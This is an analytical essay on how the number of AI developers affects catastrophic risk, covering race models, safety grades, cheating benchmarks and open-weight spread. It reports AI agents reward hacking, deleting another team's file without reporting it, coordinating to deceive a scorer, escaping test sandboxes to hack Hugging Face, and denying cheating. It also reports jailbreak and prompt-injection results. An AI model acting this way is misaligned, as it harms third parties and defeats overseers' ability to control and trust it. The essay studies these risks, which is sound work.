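P = f·[1 − (1 − u·h)ⁿ]

With f at 0.1, this gives about 2.7 per cent for 5 actors and 9.5 per cent for 50. P cannot exceed 10 per cent for any number of actors, because nine times out of ten the defence holds against all of them. With separate defences, each additional attacker has another chance to find a gap. A vaccine might well be a shared defence against many releases of the same germ, but it would not help against fifty attackers who each used a different germ.

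Actors can also fail together. Engineers call this common-cause failure, which the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines as multiple component failures from shared root causes. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists temperature, contamination and poor maintenance among typical causes, and warns that models that omit common-cause failures may dangerously underestimate risk.

Suppose a plant has ten pumps, any one of which can keep it safe, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is one in a hundred billion billion. But if 1 per cent of each pump's failures come from something that disables every pump, the chance is about one in ten thousand. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that are alike in such things as manufacturer, maintenance and environment because they may well fail for the same reason.

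AI developers are also alike in some of these ways, since many use similar training methods and tests. In the extreme case, a single hidden flaw determines whether all developers' systems are catastrophic or none are, and P is u·h·f. With no defences, P is 6 per cent whether there are 5 actors or 50.

A common cause of failure makes the pumps more dangerous and the developers less so, because the plant is safe if one pump works, whereas one developer's failure can be enough for a catastrophe. If each developer's own risk stays the same, bunching the failures together makes it more likely that none of them fails. Layers of defence behave like the pumps. Two independent layers that each fail 30 per cent of the time both fail 9 per cent of the time. If the same trick defeats both, they fail together 30 per cent of the time, and the risk from 50 actors rises from 24 to 60 per cent.

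| Assumption (u = 0.2, h = 0.3) | 5 actors | 50 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent actors, no defences | 27% | 95% |
| Independent actors, separate defences with f = 0.1 | 3.0% | 26% |
| Independent actors, one shared defence with f = 0.1 | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| No defences, nine-tenths of each actor's risk from a common cause | 8% | 30% |
| No defences, either all actors are corrected or none are | 17% | 20% |
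| No defences, all actors fail together | 6% | 6% |

The fourth row shows that the number of actors still matters a good deal unless almost all of the risk comes from common causes, even though Carlsmith was right that developers' successes and failures may be correlated.

### How correcting the leaders can change the other inputs

The weakest-link view describes this model when f is near 1. Defences then almost never stop a careless actor from causing a catastrophe, so u has to be close to zero for every actor. When f is near 0, the best defender determines the outcome, as in the best-shot view. How small f must be depends on n. Separate defences that fail once in a thousand times leave a 26 per cent risk with 5,000 actors, the same as defences that fail once in ten times with 50 actors.

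Now suppose that 5 of the 50 actors are the leaders, and that only those 5 are corrected. If nothing else changes, P falls only from 95 to 94 per cent with no defences, or from 26 to 24 per cent if f is 0.1. But f may depend on whether the leaders are corrected, because their AI systems can defend others only if those systems are trustworthy. Suppose f is 1 when the leaders are uncorrected and 0.1 when they are corrected. Correcting the same 5 actors then lowers P from 95 to 24 per cent, almost entirely because the world is better protected against the other 45.

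Correcting the leaders might also lower u for everyone else. If it halved u among the other 45, P would fall further, to 13 per cent. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) give some theoretical support for this in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. They simulated developers who tend to copy more successful competitors. The results were much like those of earlier models when every developer had the same number of competitors. But unsafe behaviour was much less common, under almost all the conditions they tried, when a few developers had far more competitors than the rest. They suggest that intervening with a well-chosen minority could influence the whole population.

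A lower share still leaves some unsafe developers, though, and if f is near 1, those few may be enough. The simulation also assumes that developers copy one another, which is doubtful for a secret military programme.

### Races in which only the winner matters

So far u and h have been fixed numbers, but competition can change them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

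Two numbers, μ and e, determine how much safety the teams give up. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk is 1 − μ/(e·n) when μ is less than e·n, and zero otherwise. The table uses this formula and the paper's two others, with e set to 0.5.

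| What each team knows | μ = 1, 2 teams | μ = 1, 5 teams | μ = 5, 2 teams | μ = 5, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because each has to cut more corners to win. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with fewer.

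In this model, the losers' carelessness can contribute to a disaster only by pushing the winner to take risks. The race ends with the first AI, so the model leaves out whatever the second team builds afterwards. This assumption makes sense if the winner can protect everyone or take control of everything. It fits less well with the summer of 2026, when systems from several companies were involved in security incidents. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the same assumption and gives a winner who has raced an 85 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

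If only the winner matters, making winning less important is a good remedy. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits. With five companies that know one another's capabilities, and μ and e both at 1, the risk without such a promise is 83 per cent. If the companies value money given to the chosen causes at 60 per cent of money they keep, promising half the profits lowers the risk to 73 per cent, and promising nine-tenths lowers it to 32 per cent. The companies would have to believe that the winner would keep its word, even though winning might make it powerful enough to resist the courts.

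### Races in which any developer can cause the disaster

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) put more weight on the chance that a group contains somebody reckless in *To regulate or not*. In their model, developers either follow safety precautions or ignore them and work faster, and over time they tend to copy whoever does best. If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the prize for finishing first is large and can be won soon, the group does better with everyone working safely when the risk of disaster from unsafe work is above 33 per cent. But with two developers, copying leads them to work safely only when that risk is above 78 per cent. With five, it has to be above 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

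In the main version of this model, the disaster hurts only the developer who caused it. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the safe developers suffer too, and found little difference when the prize was close. The difference is small because a safe developer who has lost the race has hardly any profit left to lose, and the model includes no other losses, such as people's lives.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to the formula at the start of this section, because in it a catastrophe at any company ruins all of them. Its illustration covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that three racing companies would face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe in that period. The risk would be 53 per cent with two companies, and 81 per cent with four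 or five.

The increase in these figures comes entirely from companies racing harder, not from there being more companies that might fail, because Gan holds the industry's total risk constant for any given speed. When there are two companies, they put 11 per cent of their computing power into making AI more capable. With three, the share is 50 per cent, and with four or five it is 95 per cent, the most the model allows. In another version of the model, each company adds its own fixed amount of risk. Companies may then race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

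The model also shows that one careful company might achieve little. If three companies contribute equally to a 75 per cent risk, each has about a 37 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Removing one without changing the others would lower the total only to 60 per cent. Gan finds that if one company slows almost to a halt, the other two also slow somewhat, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. A rule that made all three slow down as much would lower it to 6 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumed 75 per cent, but a company that slows down alone can't remove the risk that its rivals create.

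### Whether a bigger disaster deters anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a danger, however large, won't make everyone careful if everybody suffers the disaster no matter who causes it.

Suppose two countries can each deploy a powerful AI at a cost of 10. The AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the loser of the race gets nothing, and each country would lose 100 in a disaster. Each country then faces an expected loss of 20 from disaster whichever of them deploys, so this loss doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. Going first is better once the prize is worth more than 12.5, since an 80 per cent chance of 12.5 covers the cost of 10. But a country that counted its own expected loss from disaster would need a prize of 37.5 to justify deploying, and one that counted both countries' losses would need 62.5.

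Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", where a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, the region's upper limit would rise to 262.5 and its lower limit would stay at 12.5.

Good intentions can make matters worse. If a country thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, deploying first seems to reduce its expected losses from disaster by 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the country would rather go first even if the AI were worth nothing. Tan connects this to the unilateralist's curse.

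The argument's weakness is that it compares only going first with going second. If the rival would also hold back, waiting could avoid the disaster altogether, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan replies that once a race has begun, each side has to assume the other will carry on. Tan also expects the result to hold with more than two players.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race between two companies, each of which can stop for good. If the risk is high compared with the profits from going further, each company wants to stop as long as the other does. When each can see immediately whether the other has stopped, both stop before the technology passes a certain level. The argument extends to more companies if all of them can see one another. But if news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster is certain, and they always do if they have too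 little confidence that their rival is rational. With more companies, it seems harder to be confident that none of them is the kind that never stops.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which companies can pause and restart while safety research advances steadily. Low risk leads to racing, high risk rules out permanent racing, and intermediate risk can lead to either outcome. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their most capable systems for a while. A bigger danger can therefore deter racing, but only if each company expects the others to respond to it and can see that they have. Both models make the risk depend only on the more advanced company, so they leave out the danger from a reckless company that is behind.

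### What the two sides would have to settle

For superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares would put u, h and f all close to 1, which makes P close to 1 even if n is 1. Someone who expects careful companies to succeed can give the leaders a low u, and n then becomes important.

People also disagree about how fast n will grow. Chip controls are meant to keep n low, while Toner's plan is to lower f before n rises.

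Giving every actor the same value of u also oversimplifies. A terrorist is harder to correct than a company that wants customers, and u may also be higher for developers who are behind in the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent did. This evidence is limited because the findings came from exploratory analysis and the players risked only their own rewards.

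The disagreement about f is probably the most important for deciding whom to correct. Two people might agree that there are 50 capable actors, that u is 0.2 and that h is 0.3. If one thinks separate defences fail 10 per cent of the time and the other thinks 90 per cent, the first will put the risk at 26 per cent and the second at 94 per cent. With only 5 actors, their estimates would be 3 and 24 per cent.

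## How many developers are at the frontier and how far their safety practice differs

The world has closer to 5 capable actors or closer to 50, depending on how capable an actor must be to count. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published the same month, graded nine companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that went online in December, compares how often 20 models from at least seven developers cheat. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), describes a test of 15 open-weight models by Arena, a company that ranks AI systems. The report names developers that none of the other three comparisons includes.

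| Who was counting | Developers | Names |
|---|---|---|
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | 4 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Gray Swan | at least 7 | The same four, Moonshot, Nvidia, Z.ai |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | The same four, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Z.ai |
| All of these and 凤凰网 | at least 13 | All of the above, MiniMax, Thinking Machines |

The totals differ because the lists serve different purposes. A tester measuring how well the strongest models resist misuse can cover just four developers. The Future of Life Institute wants to shame companies into higher standards, so it has reason to include some companies with weaker models. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are on every list except Arena's, which left out models that users can't download. Here "frontier developers" means those four.

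Legislators identify frontier AI by the computing power used to train it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. As the American and European deadlines approached, the four frontier developers and Meta published fuller accounts of how they manage severe risks, according to the Future of Life Institute.

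A fixed threshold can miss a capable developer. DeepSeek's V3, once close to the best models, took less than a third of the computation set by the European threshold and about a thirtieth of that set by the Californian one. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third of its previous level each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Meanwhile, developers with growing budgets will cross the thresholds, so the law could cover more developers and still miss some that matter.

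### Measuring concentration

A list of names gives a giant and a start-up the same weight. Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index instead, which adds up the squares of everyone's shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 if one actor has everything and 0.25 if four actors have a quarter each. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same concentration.

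Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Leaving other countries out, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and H is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, equivalent to 1.2 equal actors. This is the right calculation for someone who treats each country as a single actor, for example in negotiating a treaty. But if five American companies divided their country's share equally and two Chinese companies did the same with theirs, H would be 0.167, equivalent to six equal actors, even though each country's computing power was unchanged. The even split is hypothetical, and a less even one would give a higher H.

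Small actors also barely affect the index. Fifty laboratories that held 1 per cent of the world's computing power between them would add only 0.000002 to it. Giving them so little weight makes sense in a threshold case, where protection depends on covering most of the total capacity. It is misleading for a weakest-link danger, because any one of the fifty might be enough to cause the harm.

A company's share of computing power also doesn't show how fast it is advancing, because companies can devote different portions of it to research. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean (2026), a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on research to make AI more capable and 19 per cent on serving customers. A company with half as many chips as its rival could do more of this research if it used 64 per cent of its chips for it and the rival used 20 per cent.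 Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check.

Unreleased models make every count less certain. Gray Swan tests models when they come out, but the Meta model that hacked a third party in the summer was still in development. A developer that looks months behind may have a better model it hasn't released, and a leader may be further ahead than it appears from its products. Anyone deciding which developers to correct would need to know about these internal models, and most of that information now comes from the companies.

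### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan's "reward hacking" test measures how often an AI agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scorer without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that this includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

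Each model was tested on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. The result is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
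| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Several | Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two models with the highest cheating rates, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both come from frontier developers. The open-weight models, which InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) attributes to Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, also did badly, but none cheated as often as those two. On this measure, raising other developers to the frontier standard would mean little without specifying which frontier developer and model set that standard.

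Cheating rates differ as strikingly within one company as between companies. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5 more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. It is encouraging if the newer models cheat less because developers have learned to train them better. But a company that still sells the worse model hasn't corrected the problem for its customers.

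Gray Swan's error range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of models with low scores could easily change, though hardly enough to bring Grok 4.7 near the top. The averages also don't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 per cent. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it some interest in staying on good terms with them.

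Developers rank differently on other tests. Agents often read web pages or emails in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Google's newest models were among the best at ignoring these, according to Faisal, while attackers who could try repeatedly nearly always got past one of Nvidia's. Arena took 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, such as requests for help with fraud and cyberattacks, from real conversations and put each to 15 open-weight models five times. The models complied in about 15 per cent of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often, at 3.6 per cent. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was next at 8.4 per cent, and another Chinese model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied most often, at 44.2 per cent.

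Moonshot did well at refusing dangerous requests but poorly at avoiding cheating. Refusals bear on misuse, while cheating bears more on loss of control, and neither score is a good guide to the other.

Arena's fictional criminals succeeded more often when they repeated a request. On average, a model carried out 28.8 per cent of requests at least once in five attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 56 per cent, so a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. A person refused by one model may do better by trying another than by asking the same one again.

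FAR.AI found a similar spread among frontier developers. Of the four models it tested, two had safeguards that held up against attempts to get help with serious attacks, and two had safeguards that took little effort to bypass.

### Nine companies' grades

The *AI Safety Index* tries to assess whether a company would stop a dangerous project and who inside it could make that decision, which tests of finished models don't show. Seven experts graded companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies. Grades range from F, worth 0 points, to A, worth 4.

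| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | C− | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | F |
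| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" here means preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, and the best grade for it is a D+. The difference between a D+ and an F matters little to someone who thinks the first superintelligence will be fatal unless its makers know exactly what they are doing.

The differences matter more for smaller dangers, and they don't follow national lines. The three Chinese companies average 0.74, slightly above xAI's score, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got better grades than Meta for current harms. The Chinese companies are weaker on written policies and commitments. None of the three has published a full safety framework, and the reviewers thought their grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices. The reviewers described leaving safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". That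 worry is reasonable for systems more advanced than the regulations were written to cover. But because the index relies so much on published documents, a careful company that publishes little will also get a lower score.

Uneven safety practice makes it more likely that at least one frontier developer stays uncorrected, even if the average is the same. Suppose three developers each have a 5 per cent chance of staying uncorrected and a fourth has a 60 per cent chance. If the four are independent, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one stays uncorrected. If all four had the average chance, just under 19 per cent, that would fall to 56 per cent. These numbers are invented, and safety grades can't be turned into probabilities, but a gap like the one between Anthropic and xAI makes the average grade a poor guide to whether every developer will be corrected.

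The better companies have also become less strict. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. A conditional promise is understandable from a company that expects its rivals to carry on, but if every leading company waits for the others, correcting any one of them requires a change at all of them.

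### When the weak link was a leader

OpenAI had the second-best grade in the index when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and were meant to be offline and isolated from one another. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents then escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

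Evidence collection for the index ended on June 3, so the grade doesn't reflect this. The reviewers' advice to OpenAI was still apt, though. They wanted the company to assess the risks of using a model internally before many of its staff had access to it.

Anthropic had the best grade, but its agents, like OpenAI's, reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that a British safety evaluation had also found agents running on the two companies' models taking unauthorised actions online.

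These incidents do not show that the two companies are the most careless. Their models are among the most capable, so a fault that would be harmless in a weaker system can do damage, as expected under the head-start argument. The companies also take part in more outside testing and publish more about themselves. A similar incident at a company that publishes almost nothing might never have become public.

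The summer's events count against the idea that the danger lies with laggards while the leaders can manage their own risks. A developer can do more for safety than nearly all its competitors and still be the one that fails, because the standard it has to meet rises with the power of its models.

OpenAI's model came out best in Gray Swan's test less than five months later. The company may have learned from the attack, but the score can't establish that because the test used newer models and ordinary tasks. Nor would a good score make a large group of agents safe. If each of 1,200 agents had a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, about ten would be expected to cheat, and in July the agents passed ideas to one another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most denied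 it when asked. That test was also in July, before the newest models came out.

Cheating may also lead to worse behaviour. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

### What one company's delay achieves

In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, chose to restrain itself by delaying the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted the time to improve security and alignment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the new date as January.

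Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, this delay to Anthropic's large run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The main assumption is that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Its staff can still run smaller experiments and look for better training methods, and the large run will benefit from whatever they find. Lifland's group thinks the median is slightly too low.

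The group expects more from Anthropic's other promise, not to use a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable until 14 days after training it. The table compares this promise with stronger measures. The first three rows come from Lifland's group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses that group's model, is the source for the fourth row. The last row comes from Larsen and Dean.

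| Measure | What it postpones | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day or 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 or 126 days |
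| Research to improve AI limited to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | The period when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

The waits have a larger effect because they apply repeatedly. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can still keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

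Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per model generation so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations remain, the waits would total 84 days.

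The case for the delay is stronger than the figure of two or three days suggests, because that figure measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. If six weeks of security work prevented someone from stealing the next model, or uncovered a fault in its training, that would be a benefit even if those capabilities arrived no later. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following the law he proposes, and Lifland sees some value in practising a waiting period before it is urgently needed. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

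Anthropic's earlier promise to admit outside evaluators also gives some reason to hope that others will follow. Amodei notes that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement, has since called for similar steps across the industry, though Anthropic's example may not have been the reason. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the new measures. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that a short delay would ruin a company.

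No matter how long one company waited, the world would gain only the time its nearest rival took to catch up, unless that rival waited too. Gaining the year Larsen and Dean describe would require a limit on the leading companies together, with auditors to check their figures. They think even that would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to put a more durable agreement in place.

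## How quickly dangerous capabilities spread beyond the leaders

Within months, a model similar to a leading company's may be available to anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish independently. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, had reported similarly strong abilities in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone could download.

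### Five ways a capability spreads

Downloading a finished model is usually the cheapest way to get a dangerous capability, because somebody else has paid to train it. Other routes take more money, skill or access.

| Route | What the new actor saves | What the new actor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | The whole cost of training | Chips to run the model, bought or rented, and modest technical skill |
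| Distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) | Much of the cost of training | Access to the stronger model, chips for training and experienced researchers |
| Theft of weights | The whole cost of training | Skilled hackers or an insider, and chips to run the model |
| Published methods | Some of the research | Researchers who can apply the methods, and chips for a full training run |
| Falling training cost | Part of the cost of training | Researchers, data and a smaller number of chips |

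The number of chips a downloaded model needs depends mainly on its size. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of four of Nvidia's H100 chips, and running the model takes some extra memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, and would fill 35 chips. Someone with Toner's eight chips in a basement could therefore run GLM-5.3 but not Kimi K3. Those eight chips would cost about $250,000 to buy at 2025 prices and far less to rent for a few days. The hardware needed for a given ability also shrinks over time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier's performance within a year.

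In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, Amodei said this takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though he didn't think it could make them equal. The White House had similarly said in an April memorandum that distilled models look comparable on selected tests but don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cybersecurity ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

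This disagreement affects whether a slowdown by the leaders would also slow their followers. Followers that depend on answers from the leaders' models will slow down too when the leaders keep their best models to themselves, but followers will catch up if they can make large improvements by their own methods. GLM-5.3 is some evidence that they can. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got all the improvement from post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model particular skills. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to write attack code had more than doubled from GLM-5.2. Post-training can itself use another model's answers, though, so the example doesn't establish how independent Z.ai is. It makes one of Toner's worries more realistic,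 because GLM-5.2 was already in circulation when Z.ai discovered how much better at hacking the same base model could become.

A model can spread through theft even if its developer never releases it. A state that steals one will probably keep it secret, so the number of capable actors may rise by only one. Published methods and cheaper training spread capabilities more slowly, but no company can stop that spread by securing its own computers.

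### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, add new filters or switch the model off. A developer that publishes the model's weights loses these options permanently, as the British government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Other people can copy the model, pass it on and run it on private systems that nobody monitors.

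The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down in a crisis. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that open-weight models can't have a kill switch, and that the bill covers only copies that a company hosts.

The developer therefore has to find any serious fault before release. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

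### How far behind the open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a general ability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November and matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since.

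For cybersecurity, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and 165 for Mythos Preview. They report that the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

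AISI ran two sets of its own tests on GLM-5.2. One had 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The other simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averaged the gap on Epoch AI's general index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated it from the length of tasks that models can complete.

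| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon's Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
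| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

The lag estimates differ partly because they use different end dates. Lee and Barry counted back from October, but GLM-5.3's weights had been public since the end of August. If they had counted to the release date, as in Raschka's method, their lag would be about five months, which fits the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

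The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found across 17 sets of tests that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle new problems.

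A single release can also change the measured lag. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the lag peaked at nearly ten months around December 2024, while the LessWrong post found it smallest around January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 between the two dates. AISI found that the cybersecurity lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025. But its tests couldn't show whether open-weight developers would also match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

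All these figures compare public models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind Anthropic, rather than two, when it was released. The lag behind the leaders' unreleased models is therefore longer than the published lags.

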